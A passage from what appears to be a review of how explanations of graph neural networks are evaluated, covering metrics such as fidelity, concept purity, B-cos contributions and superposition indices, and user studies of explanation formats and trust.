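I2 has the same fault as Fid+ because it always deletes the whole explanation, so padding the explanation does not lower the score. Proszewska and Siddharth also leave out sparsity, because it can reward explanations that omit important features. As a result, none of the measures directly penalises a large explanation on a dataset without references.

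### What AIM found

Many existing explainers are poorly suited to graph kernel networks, so Proszewska and Siddharth wrote their own, SHAPExplainer. It computes a Shapley value for each concept's effect on the prediction and divides this value among the nodes in proportion to their similarity to the concept. If a concept has a Shapley value of 0.6 and three nodes have similarities of 2, 1 and 1, the nodes receive 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15.

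The reversal in the invented example also occurs in the real results for BA-2Motifs. The table gives A1 for ProtGNN and three graph kernel networks. Proszewska and Siddharth based the design of XGKN, a new network, on the AIM results for the others.

| Network | Standard Shapley sampling | SHAPExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| KerGNN | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| ProtGNN | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |
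| GKNN | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| XGKN | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |

GKNN and XGKN rank as the two worst networks with one explainer and the two best with the other. Five of the 25 nodes in a graph belong to the motif, so an explanation that marked every node would score 0.20. Against that baseline, standard Shapley sampling provided no useful information about either network.

AIM deals with this by pairing each network with the explainer that suits it best. This is fairer than averaging, but the score then reflects the best explanations extracted so far. A new explainer raised GKNN's score from 0.20 to 0.49 without any change to the network, and another might raise KerGNN's.

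An ordinary graph isomorphism network with its best explainer scores 0.51 on BA-2Motifs, about the same as GKNN and well above ProtGNN and KerGNN. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that interpretable components do not guarantee good explanations. This is plausible, but A1 assumes that every network used the motif rather than average degree.

ProtGNN did better than the older graph kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity but worse on robustness. Consistency was low for all three, especially on real data, and many concepts were redundant. When Proszewska and Siddharth randomly altered the concepts, the instance-level explanations changed little. The researchers suggest that the networks may not be using their concepts as intended, which would undermine the case for calling them interpretable. However, an insensitive explainer would produce the same result. An explainer that marked random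 nodes would score well on M1 and M2, because its explanations would change whatever happened to the concepts. These measures therefore only make sense alongside consistency.

AIM has no overall score, by design. Someone comparing two networks still has to decide whether robustness matters more than necessity, how strongly to alter the graphs, and what to do about ordinary GNNs, which have no concepts and so no scores for A2 or M1 to M3. They also have to choose a cut-off for the importance scores. Where references exist, Proszewska and Siddharth use the cut-off with the highest A1, which somewhat inflates the reported accuracy. Moving the cut-off one step in either direction lowers KerGNN's A1 on BA-2Motifs from 0.33 to about 0.26, though they found no statistically significant differences.

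XGKN scores better than earlier graph kernel networks on many of the measures. This shows that AIM can guide a design, but it doesn't validate AIM, because Proszewska and Siddharth designed XGKN to improve on several of those measures.

### Scoring a picture of a whole class

Most GNNs have no filters or prototypes to inspect, but researchers can still produce a model-level explanation by searching for a graph that the network assigns to a class with high probability. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into graphs like those in the training data. The method, DiGNNExplainer, generates 1,536 small candidate graphs and discards any that link node types never linked in the real data. For each class, it keeps the candidate that the GNN assigns to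 that class with the highest probability.

They report two scores separately:

Predictive faithfulness = average over classes of the GNN's probability for the class, given its explanation graph

Ground-truth faithfulness = average over classes of the share of reference motifs that the explanation graph contains

The two can differ widely. IMDB is a graph of films, directors and actors, and XGNN is an older method that builds explanation graphs by reinforcement learning. Das and Heindorf used the variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, as a baseline.

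| Method | Dataset | Predictive faithfulness | Ground-truth faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | IMDB | 0.999 | 0.360 |
| DiGNNExplainer | IMDB | 0.974 | 0.913 |
| XGNN | MUTAG | 0.952 | 0.367 |
| DiGNNExplainer | MUTAG | 1.000 | 0.425 |
| DiGNNExplainer | Tree-Grid | 0.507 | 0.893 |

The GNN gave high probabilities to the autoencoder's graphs for IMDB, even though they contained few of the reference motifs. A single combined score would have hidden this. Das and Heindorf point out that a GNN can give a high probability to a graph that would never occur in practice, and they use the second score to guard against this.

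DiGNNExplainer chooses each graph because it has the highest predicted probability. Predictive faithfulness is that same probability, so high values partly result from how the graphs are chosen. Das and Heindorf attribute the low value on Tree-Grid to a GNN that is heavily biased towards one class. If they are right, that score reflects a weakness of the network rather than of the explanation.

Ground-truth faithfulness measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the reference motifs come from the data. For IMDB and MUTAG, Das and Heindorf found the motifs without using the GNN, by running an algorithm that divides a graph into densely linked groups. For three of the artificial datasets, including Tree-Grid, they used the same motifs for every class, so an explanation graph for the wrong class could receive a perfect score.

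A high score on both measures would still leave out part of what the network does. If a GNN predicts "toxic" when a molecule contains either of two chemical groups, one graph per class may show only the group that gives the higher probability. Das and Heindorf mention that their software can return several graphs per class, which would help, but then someone has to decide how many to inspect.

### Completeness and purity of concepts

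A different way to describe a whole network is to list the concepts it has learned. *GCExplainer* (2021), by Magister and colleagues, uses k-means to cluster a GNN's internal representations and treats each cluster as a concept. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and decides what they have in common. The person also helps choose the number of clusters.

Concept completeness is the accuracy of a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, that predicts an input's label from its concept alone. Suppose a network sorts 100 molecules into three concept clusters, and the tree assigns each cluster its most common label. If 92 molecules get the right label, completeness is 92%.

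Purity measures how alike the examples of a concept are. A later paper by Magister and colleagues, *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), computes it as the graph edit distance between examples, which is the number of additions, deletions and other changes needed to turn one graph into another, so zero is a perfect score. On BA-Shapes, a network with a built-in module for forming concepts had better purity than GCExplainer applied to an ordinary GNN, for every architecture tested.

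Neither formula includes the name a person gives the concept, so a wrong name doesn't change either score. Suppose a network trained on BA-2Motifs classifies graphs by average degree, and its representations form one cluster of house graphs and one of ring graphs. Completeness is 100%, and purity is also perfect if the researcher crops the examples to the motifs. A person looking at the examples would probably name the clusters "house" and "ring", although the network never used either shape.

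Purity can also fail to match the way people group things. A chemist may group fluorine, chlorine and bromine as halogens, but a concept that contains all three is impure if the edit distance counts different atoms as different. Conversely, a house and a five-node ring differ by a single edge, so a concept that mixes them has a distance of at most 1 between its examples, even though most people would see two different shapes.

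The number of clusters affects both scores. With two clusters that match the two classes, completeness is perfect, but the concepts may be just "positive" and "negative". If every input has its own cluster, purity is perfect because there is nothing within a cluster to compare, but the reader must learn as many concepts as there are inputs.

### An exact account that is hard to follow

Some designers try to avoid these problems by building the explanation into the network's computation. GSAT only partly does this. According to *i-WiViG* (2025), a paper on interpretable GNNs for images, GSAT estimates a probability for each edge and uses it as the edge's weight, and the edges with the highest weights form the explanation. An edge with a weight of 0.4 may therefore be left out of the explanation but still pass on a weakened message. Such designs can also produce degenerate explanations.

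Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, offer a complete account of how each output adds up. They replace the usual layers of a graph isomorphism network with B-cos transforms:

output = length of x × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of cos(x, w)

Here x is the input vector, w is a learned weight vector of length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely their directions match. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear layer. A higher B suppresses inputs that match the weights poorly. The output always equals the input multiplied by weights that depend on that input, even when layers are stacked and messages are summed. Every prediction is therefore an exact sum of contributions, one for each feature of each node.

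On BA-2Motifs, these contributions have a Jaccard overlap of 0.84 with the planted motif, compared with 0.57 for GSAT and 0.57 for GNNExplainer applied to an ordinary network. The method loses some accuracy on real molecules, where the F1 score falls from 0.80 to 0.72 on one dataset and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with a reference measures plausibility, but argue that they don't need to test faithfulness because the contributions add up to the prediction by construction. Their comparison also changes the network and the explainer together, so the 0.84 could arise because B-cos describes its network more accurately or because the network relies more fully on the motif.

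Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still mislead a reader about a feature's effect. For example, a single B-cos transform with B = 2, weights (0, 1) and input (3, 4) outputs 5 × 0.8² = 3.2, because the input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.8. The decomposition assigns all 3.2 to the second feature and nothing to the first. But if the first feature is set to zero, the input has length 4, the cosine rises to 1 and the output becomes 4. The first feature was therefore lowering the output by 0.8, because it turned the input away from the weights.

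The decomposition correctly shows how the output adds up, but not what would happen if part of the input changed, which a chemist who wants to modify a molecule needs to know. Groß and colleagues note that common networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, can be rewritten exactly in a similar way. They argue that B-cos contributions are more meaningful because a high output requires the weights to match the input closely. The case for B-cos therefore depends more on that match than on exactness.

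The list of contributions also grows with the size of the graph. A graph with 75 nodes and four features per node has 300 contributions for each class. Groß and colleagues add up the contributions for each node and show only the top nodes, which is much easier to read but no longer accounts for the whole prediction. The weights behind the contributions also change with every graph, and the list doesn't explain why they have those values.

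A similar distinction applies to networks that pass concepts to a linear classifier. *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (2023) calls such a model completely interpretable up to its final classifier, because the classifier takes a simple weighted sum of interpretable concepts. A person could check a prediction by hand if the model used five familiar concepts. If it used 500, or concepts that nobody can name, the weighted sum would explain the prediction just as exactly, but the model would fail Lipton's test that a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time.

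### Measuring the features inside a network

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) proposes two measures of superposition that are computed directly from a network's internal representations, so they need no explanations of individual predictions. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting several features share a direction in its internal vectors. This makes the individual numbers in a vector hard to interpret, because each may respond to several unrelated things.

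They first need a direction for each feature. One way to get it is to train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept such as "this node is in a triangle" from the network's vectors, and to use the probe's weights as the direction. The superposition index is then:

SI = number of features / effective number of dimensions that their directions occupy

Four feature directions at right angles occupy four dimensions, so SI is 1. If the four directions lie in a plane and spread evenly across it, SI is 2. The second measure, Welch-normalized overlap, is the average squared cosine between pairs of directions, rescaled so that 0 is the least overlap possible in the occupied dimensions and 1 is the overlap random directions would give.

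The main test used graphs with rings of three to six nodes, where each label depended on a particular pair of ring sizes. The networks had 16 dimensions for four ring concepts, so every concept could have had its own direction. But in 88% of runs with a graph convolution network and average pooling, at least two concepts had nearly parallel directions in the node vectors (an absolute cosine above 0.9). For the graph isomorphism network, the share was 44%. Taking the maximum over nodes instead of the average reduced these shares to 79% and 41%. Many highly accurate networks had a lot of overlap, so high accuracy did not indicate that features were well separated.

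SI and the overlap score don't always show whether concepts can be told apart. Suppose two concepts share one direction exactly, and two others share a second direction at right angles to it. The concepts within each pair are indistinguishable, yet SI is 2 and the overlap score is a perfect 0. Four concepts with directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane get the same two scores, even though each has its own direction. The count of nearly parallel pairs, which Pertl and colleagues also report, separates these cases.

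These measures also depend on the researcher's list of concepts, so they miss any concept that isn't on it. A probe can also find a concept that the network represents but does not use. Pertl and colleagues count a concept as present if its probe reaches an AUC of 0.60, which is not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so some of the directions may be imprecise. They recommend somewhat wider layers and sharper pooling to improve interpretability, but their evidence is about the angles between directions, not whether people find the network easier to understand.

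## Do better scores mean that people understand the network better?

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Few researchers have run such experiments for GNN explanations, and most of those who have asked participants what they thought of an explanation rather than what they had learned about the network. A reader may be satisfied with a clear explanation and still be unable to predict what the network would do with another graph.

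### What a study with people can measure

| Outcome | Typical question or task | How it can improve without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these explanations do you prefer? | One is shorter or better laid out |
| Trust | Do you trust the prediction more now? | The explanation makes a wrong prediction sound reasonable |
| Convincingness | Does this justify the prediction? | The argument is good, but the network did not use it |
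| Agreement with one's own reasoning | Which explanation marks what matters? | The network relied on something else |
| Prediction of the network | What will it output for this graph, or after this change? | Participants solve the task themselves, or the explanation gives away the label |
| Better decisions | Should we test this drug? | The explanation contains useful facts that the network ignored |

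People understand a network if they have a correct idea of how its output depends on its input. The most direct evidence of this is that they can predict the output, because researchers can check each prediction against what the network does. Whether people like an explanation, trust it or find it convincing is their opinion of it, and whether it agrees with their own reasoning is its plausibility. People often want explanations so that they can make better decisions, but better decisions show understanding only if they result from knowing when the network is reliable.

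Altered graphs make the prediction test stricter. Someone who wrongly believes that the invented house-detecting network also looks for rings will still predict the label of every ordinary graph correctly. But if a researcher breaks up the ring, that person will incorrectly expect the label to change.

### Choosing the best explanation of a film review

The user study by Wu and colleagues is useful because it compares people's choices with metric scores for the same explainers. Each of the 70 volunteers answered 10 questions drawn from a pool of 32 film reviews. Each question showed a sentence, its sentiment (positive or negative) and several explanations drawn as word graphs, with more important features in darker colours. Participants picked one or more explanations as the best.

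The table compares the resulting ranking with the rankings from two metrics. One metric uses the network's output on the explanation subgraph alone, and the other, the adjusted score, fills in the missing part of the graph. SA is a gradient method, and Screener adds edges one at a time according to their estimated effect.

| Explainer | Average score from participants | Rank by participants | Rank by subgraph alone | Rank by adjusted score |
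|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 6.42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.21 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| SA | 4.48 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GNNExplainer | 4.26 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| CXPlain | 3.93 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| PGM-Explainer | 1.68 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Both metrics rank the participants' top explainer first and place CXPlain higher than the participants did. The adjustment brings the overall ranking slightly closer to theirs, but it moves GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer further from where the participants placed them. With only six explainers, a random ordering would match the participants' ranking as well as the subgraph-alone score does about 9% of the time, and as well as the adjusted score does about 7% of the time, so neither match is strong evidence of agreement.

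The wording of the task also limits the result. Participants had to say why a sentence was negative or positive, and the instructions described a good explanation as concise, informative and a rational cause of the sentence's sentiment. For the sentence "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", the instructions suggested the explanation that marks "ordeal". These criteria don't concern the GNN, so if the network had classified the sentence by the phrase "more of", a faithful explanation would have lost to the one that marks "ordeal".

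### Ratings of stories and pictures

Other researchers suspect that the problem is the form of the explanation, since most people find subgraphs hard to read. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) used a language model to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. They tested it with 15 academic machine-learning researchers and five people who worked in industry. One GNN predicted whether a basketball player earns more than the median salary, and another predicted film ratings. For each task, participants saw GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores alone, the narrative alone, and the two together. They rated each version from 1 to 5 on eight statements.

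| Statement about | Subgraph and feature scores | Narrative | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincingness | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
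| Likelihood of using it | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The narrative alone did significantly better than GNNExplainer on understandability, satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for telling others. The two combined did significantly better on all eight statements, and 19 of the 20 participants called narratives a useful addition. However, the first statement, "I find the explanation understandable", is about the text, and participants did not have to show that they understood the GNN.

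The study also shows that a better rating need not reflect a more faithful explanation, although that was not its purpose. The language model wrote each narrative from the subgraph and feature scores that GNNExplainer had already produced, so a fidelity test of that subgraph would give the same result for the picture and the narrative. Yet their understandability ratings differ by a full point.

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, compared text with pictures more directly. Their method picks representative nodes, called exemplars, from each class. A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short program, revises the program where its output differs from the GNN's, and translates it into plain English. In the survey, 60 people with at least basic knowledge of machine learning answered five questions each. For each question, they saw a written rule and a subgraph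 picture for the same class and chose the one that better communicated the model's reasoning.

Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the picture. (An appendix gives the total as 275, which doesn't match.) The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a question with a deliberately small and simple picture. This suggests people were avoiding cluttered graphs rather than simply favouring words.

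Armgaan and colleagues left node features out of the survey's text to keep the comparison fair, because a picture cannot show a vector of 128 numbers. This was a sensible control, but it meant that for two of the survey's three datasets, participants did not judge the full rules whose fidelity the paper reports. The survey supports text as a format, but it doesn't show that people learn more from the rules that score better.

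### When the judges are the authors

*From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents GSPELL, which also uses a language model. GSPELL converts the GNN's internal vectors into a form the language model can take as input, then prompts the language model to identify which neighbouring nodes support the prediction. These nodes form the explanation subgraph.

The authors themselves served as the experts who compared GSPELL with GNNExplainer. One judged explanations for Cora, a citation network of computer-science papers, and four judged explanations for a network of Amazon products. The evaluation covered 10 predictions, with the same eight dimensions as the narrative study. (The description of the procedure also mentions three experts, without explaining the difference.)

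On Cora, GSPELL's average was higher for trust (3.1 against 2.7) and convincingness (3.7 against 3.3) but lower for insight (3.1 against 3.3). The order reversed on the Amazon data, where GSPELL averaged lower for trust (3.05 against 3.30) and convincingness (2.93 against 3.08) but higher for insight (3.25 against 2.95). The differences are all less than half a point, with standard deviations from about 0.7 to 1.6, and one person's ratings of a handful of papers cannot establish differences that small.

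Baghershahi and colleagues hid the name of the method and randomised the order, but the judges could probably still tell the methods apart on Cora, where GNNExplainer's explanations average about 18 nodes and GSPELL's about two. The judges also saw each explanation as a list of its nodes' texts, so their ratings reflect which nodes the methods selected and provide little evidence about whether GSPELL's written reasons help anyone.

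### Experts in drug research

Specialists who use a GNN at work are a more relevant group. TxGNN is a GNN that suggests existing drugs for 17,080 diseases, including some with no treatment. Its Explainer module shows a prediction as paths through a graph of medical knowledge, such as a path from a drug to a protein to a disease. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, by TxGNN's developers, reports encouraging results from a human evaluation of the Explainer on accuracy, trust, usefulness and time efficiency.

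These outcomes matter to the system's users, since doctors want to find promising drugs quickly, but they are weaker evidence that people understand the network. A path contains medical facts, and a doctor who reads that a drug acts on a relevant protein may judge the drug more accurately even if the GNN ignored that protein. Researchers could check this by showing some participants other true paths between the same drug and disease. If those paths helped just as much, the benefit would come from the medical facts rather than from insight into the GNN.

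*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) describes DrugExplorer, another system for the same field, which lets specialists compare explanation paths at different levels of detail. The specialists who tested it wanted more specific details, and found the simplified versions neither useful nor close to how they normally reason. Many metrics instead reward small explanations, on the assumption that they are easier to use.

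According to Habibi and colleagues, technical needs have shaped GNN explanations more than users' needs. They list seven things that a user might want to do:

- ask why the network made a prediction
- ask why it did not make a different one
- ask what would happen if the input changed
- ask how to obtain a different prediction
- find similar inputs with similar predictions
- compare explanations of positive and negative examples
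- compare the results of different networks on the same data

Fidelity scores mainly concern the first of these. The third and fourth are closer to a test of understanding, because a researcher can make the change and check whether the user predicted the result correctly. Habibi and colleagues built two prototypes for a GNN that predicts a hardship score for Chicago neighbourhoods. A flat map supports only "why", while a virtual-reality version also supports "why not", "what if" and "what else". They had not yet evaluated either prototype in real use, so the list remains a design proposal.

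Methods for testing explanations of text and images do not transfer easily to graphs. The same subgraph can look quite different in two drawings, and comparing several nodes and links at once takes a lot of effort. A participant may fail a test because of the layout even if the explanation is good.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

A limited search found no GNN study that clearly scores people on predicting the network's output. The closest is *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), which examines simulatability, or how well an explanation lets a person reproduce the prediction, and counterfactual relevance, which concerns how the prediction changes when part of the explanation does. The researchers conjectured that people first check quickly whether they can reproduce the prediction from the explanation, and reason about changes only if they can.

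Each participant evaluated ten explanation subgraphs for simulatability. For each of five nodes, they saw the original graph, an explanation and two reduced versions of that explanation. Colours showed the GNN's predictions for the nodes, and the sample pictures include the network's class probabilities for each subgraph. A person who can already see the output is judging whether an explanation makes sense of it, which is easier than predicting the output.

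Researchers have run stricter tests of understanding on other kinds of model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 online participants guessed what two classifiers would predict for written reviews, then edited the reviews to make the classifiers less confident. Participants earned a bonus for correct guesses and for successful edits.

None of the explanations helped people guess the predictions, but two helped with the editing: a general description of how the more complex model behaves and the list of word weights for the simpler one. People can therefore learn something useful about a model without getting better at guessing its predictions, which is the most obvious test. A study with only one task would have missed this. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) also combines the two kinds of task, in a questionnaire about a network that classifies students'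 actions. People predict the network's label in one part, and in the other they are told the label and answer questions that test counterfactual reasoning.

Measuring the benefit of an explanation also requires a baseline. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) uses a simple one:

Explanation effect = accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy before

Participants study 20 reviews with the model's predictions, predict its output for 10 new reviews, see explanations, and then predict the same 10 again. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but a second attempt at the same reviews could help by itself. A control group that made both sets of predictions without seeing explanations would measure that effect.

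*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) may have the best design for a GNN study to copy, since it varies the correctness of the explanation and little else. Participants see a line plot with a heatmap over it and predict which of two classes an AI will assign. The heatmap overlaps the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants learn the AI's answer after every training example but not during the test.

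A GNN version could start with a hand-built network, so that the researcher knows which edges it uses. Different groups would see explanations of different quality, each with its fidelity score, and would then predict the network's output on new graphs. If people who saw higher-scoring explanations predicted more accurately, the metric would pass the last of the four tests, at least for that network.

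Such a study would have to avoid two mistakes. One is to use a task that people can do without thinking about the network. Suppose there are two classes, participants classify 95% of graphs correctly, the network classifies 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Participants asked to predict the network's output could simply give their own answers and be right 86% of the time. The test therefore needs plenty of graphs on which the network is wrong.

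The other mistake is to show explanations during the test. If the explanations only signalled the label, like the green and violet nodes in the earlier example, participants would learn the code within a few examples and predict every output correctly without finding out what the network compares. Removing the explanations before the test would reveal that they had learned only the code.

### Three ways a good score can mislead

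An explanation can be short and easy to read but contain almost no information. Baghershahi and colleagues included a baseline that always returns only the target node. On Cora, the GNN repeated its original prediction from that node alone 77.5% of the time. But the baseline gives the same explanation for every prediction, and in the other 22.5% of cases it leaves out neighbours that changed the result.

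An explanation can also be too large for anyone to use. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, GNNExplainer's subgraphs preserved 99.0% of predictions but contained 1,931 nodes on average, about a sixth of the graph. Their faithfulness is also doubtful, because removing them lowered the GNN's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, as much as removing a random set of the same size. Most of the high score probably comes from how much of the graph each explanation includes.

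The rules of Armgaan and colleagues are much shorter and match the GNN's predictions on 78% to 93% of test nodes, depending on the dataset. These percentages may not reflect how well a reader could use the rules to predict the GNN's output from the input alone, because the rules can refer to the labels that the GNN assigns to a node's neighbours. To apply such a rule to a new graph, a reader would first have to run the GNN on the neighbours.

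The third problem is that a convincing explanation can lead people to trust the network more than they should. One of the narratives by Cedro and Martens explains why the GNN predicted a high salary for a basketball player. It describes the player's position, small forward, as central to the prediction and adds that players in this versatile role often earn more. GNNExplainer had given its highest importance score, 0.615, to a different position, power forward-centre, which the narrative never mentions. GNNExplainer's output also contains nothing about versatility. The language model added that plausible explanation itself, and a reader would naturally assume that it describes how the network made its prediction.

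Showing the narrative together with GNNExplainer's output raised the trust rating from 3.3 to 4.2. Trust should rise when the network is right and fall when it is wrong, but the study did not report the two cases separately, so it is unclear whether the increase is good. Baghershahi and colleagues warn that their own method's explanations may not reflect how the GNN decided and could lead people to trust it too much.

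Invented reasons like these can still get high fidelity scores. In another of their baselines, a language model received the nodes' texts and the GNN's prediction but nothing from inside the GNN, so it could only guess which texts were relevant to the label. On Cora, the nodes it chose preserved 94.5% of predictions, compared with 86.5% for GSPELL, though it also chose more nodes (3.3 on average versus 2.1). Despite this high fidelity, Baghershahi and colleagues reject the approach in principle, because a different network with the same predictions would receive the same explanations.

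### The case for leaving people out

Ratings may be such poor evidence because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge faithfulness without already knowing what the model computed. One rule found by Armgaan and colleagues supports this argument. It comes from a GNN that predicts which users in a question-and-answer site's network will remain active. In the data, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described inactive users surrounded by other inactive users.

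Anyone who knew the data would have marked this rule as wrong. But when the researchers looked at the GNN's predictions, they found that the network had also labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive. The rule accurately described a network that had learned the wrong pattern. A panel of experts would probably have preferred a rule that matched the data, even though it would have hidden the network's mistake.

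*Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (BK, Ganesan and colleagues, 2021) adds that people who know a subject well may overlook gaps in an explanation because they fill them in from memory. The paper calls for automatic checks before any human evaluation. For instance, if a GNN predicts that two people are married, a program could look for a news article that mentions the marriage. This avoids the subjectivity of ratings, but it has the same flaw as asking an expert, because the article can confirm the prediction even if the GNN reached it for an unrelated reason.

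These arguments count against asking people to approve explanations, but much less against asking them to predict the network's output. Someone who had learned the rule about inactive users could predict errors that an expert on the site would not expect.

BK and colleagues also object that user studies can be prohibitively expensive, though the cost depends on the participants. Doctors and chemists are expensive to recruit, but many questions about artificial graphs need no specialist knowledge, and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* tested its 173 participants for about $4,000.

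## What can qualitative evidence show?

Many papers on GNN explanations include pictures of individual explanations next to their scores, as Ying and colleagues did for GNNExplainer. Researchers also read explanations to find out why a network failed or whether it learned something it shouldn't have. This evidence is qualitative because someone examines particular cases and describes what they see. It can reveal problems that no score was designed to measure, but the description still needs checking.

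| Indicator | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting individual explanations | The explainer's output looks sensible or odd in these cases | Whether the network used the marked part, and how typical the cases are |
| Expert review of recurring patterns | The patterns fit or contradict what specialists know | Whether the network learned the patterns or the experts expected them |
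| Visualizing learned representations | The network separates certain groups of inputs at a certain layer | Whether its predictions depend on that separation |
| Comparing correct and incorrect predictions | Errors tend to occur together with some property | Whether the property causes the errors |
| Finding a shortcut and confirming it by experiment | The output depends on the shortcut in the tested cases | How often the shortcut matters elsewhere |

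### Four readings of mutagenic molecules

Yuan and colleagues counted it as a success when SubgraphX marked carbon rings in mutagenic molecules. *DEGREE* (2023), which presents an explainer of the same name, compared the two methods on similar molecules. SubgraphX again marked only carbon rings, but the paper counted this as a failure because it attributed the mutations to the N–H or N–O bonds that DEGREE had marked.

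*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) praises its own method, RCExplainer, for finding both NO₂ groups in a compound. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of explainers, treats the NO₂ group together with the benzene ring that holds it as the ideal explanation. These standards come from chemistry, and the papers did not all explain the same network. Marking only the ring could therefore be correct for one network and wrong for another, and the pictures cannot show which network it is correct for.

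The same problem occurs with artificial graphs. In one of RCExplainer's examples, the node being examined belongs to two house shapes, the planted one and another that includes nodes from a different community. The researchers treat only the planted house as correct because of how they built the data, but the network might have used either.

*GNNX-BENCH* also consulted several chemists. They preferred the output of CF², which removed an entire NO₂ group to change the prediction. RCExplainer's explanation was more compact and did well statistically, but it meant little to a specialist. The chemists' preference is evidence only of plausibility. Chemists are better placed to judge whether an altered molecule could exist. *GNNX-BENCH* found that impossible molecules were common among the explanations, and CF² produced one in the second example.

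### Choosing and presenting the cases

Selected examples can make a poor explainer look reliable. If an explainer marks the NO₂ group in only 15% of 200 molecules, its designers still have 30 convincing pictures to choose from. Random selection prevents this. If a reviewer draws 20 molecules at random and sees the group marked in all of them, the true share is probably above 86%, because a share of 86% would produce that result only about one time in twenty. *DEGREE* selected its molecules at random, but only from among similar ones.

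Choosing extreme cases on purpose is reasonable when trying to find out why a network fails, but any pattern in the failures then has to be compared with the successes. Suppose 12 of the 16 worst predictions involve a node with an unusually large number of links. If 75% of the correct predictions also involve such a node, the pattern is not evidence that these nodes cause the failures.

The way an explanation is drawn can also influence the reader. Yuan and colleagues list connectedness among the visual advantages of SubgraphX's explanations. But SubgraphX searches only connected subgraphs, so its explanations would look connected even if the network relied on scattered evidence. Drawing every method's output on the same fixed layout removes some of this advantage, and showing the full graph beside the explanation lets the reader see what the explainer left out.

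Hiding the method's name helps reduce the influence of viewers' expectations, as long as the size or shape of the explanations does not reveal the method. Another control is to run the same explainer on an untrained network with random weights and mix those pictures with the ones from the trained network. Suppose a chemist sees a marked NO₂ group in 18 of 20 pictures from the trained network and in 15 of 20 from the untrained one. Then most of the apparent pattern does not come from training. The explainer may favour nitrogen and oxygen because they are rarer than carbon in these molecules.

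### What physicists learned about NuGraph2

NuGraph2 is a GNN that analyses data from neutrino detectors filled with liquid argon. Charged particles leave trails of electrical signals, called hits, and the network labels each hit by the type of particle that produced it, with about 95% accuracy. Each hit is a node, and a geometric algorithm links nearby hits, so the edges need not have any physical meaning.

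In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) first tried GNNExplainer on 16 graphs with especially bad predictions, few enough to inspect by eye. On one event where the network had mislabelled an entire track, Fid+ and Fid− were both about 0.95, meaning that the prediction was ruined both by removing the explanation and by keeping only the explanation. The edges also had nearly uniform importance, so inspecting them did not reveal a cause. Separate explanations for the correctly and incorrectly labelled hits scored almost the same, so comparing them did not help either.

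Voetberg and colleagues suspected that the graphs contained too many redundant edges for GNNExplainer to single any out, and tested this by limiting the number of edges per node. A limit of 20 did not significantly change performance. A limit of 12, which removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs, made it only slightly worse, so some edges are dispensable. However, redundancy alone should have made both fidelity scores low, as in the molecule with two toxic groups. A network that fails on any heavily reduced graph would explain the scores better.

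The researchers then stopped the network after various rounds of message passing and measured how well its internal vectors for the hits clustered by particle type. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. The table shows three of the classes. Michel electrons, which come from decaying muons, are the rarest class in the training data.

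| Class | Before message passing | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ionizing particles | 0.0085 | 0.0052 | 0.0065 | 0.0122 |
| Minimum ionizing particles | 0.0064 | 0.0056 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 |
| Michel electrons | 0.0098 | 0.0059 | 0.0055 | 0.0034 |

Scores fell for every class after the first round, and Voetberg and colleagues concluded that a hit's immediate neighbours are not useful for classifying it. They also trained probes to recover concepts from the vectors at each stage. The probes improved fastest in the early rounds, and the researchers concluded that the relevant information is mostly local, which is hard to reconcile with their first conclusion.

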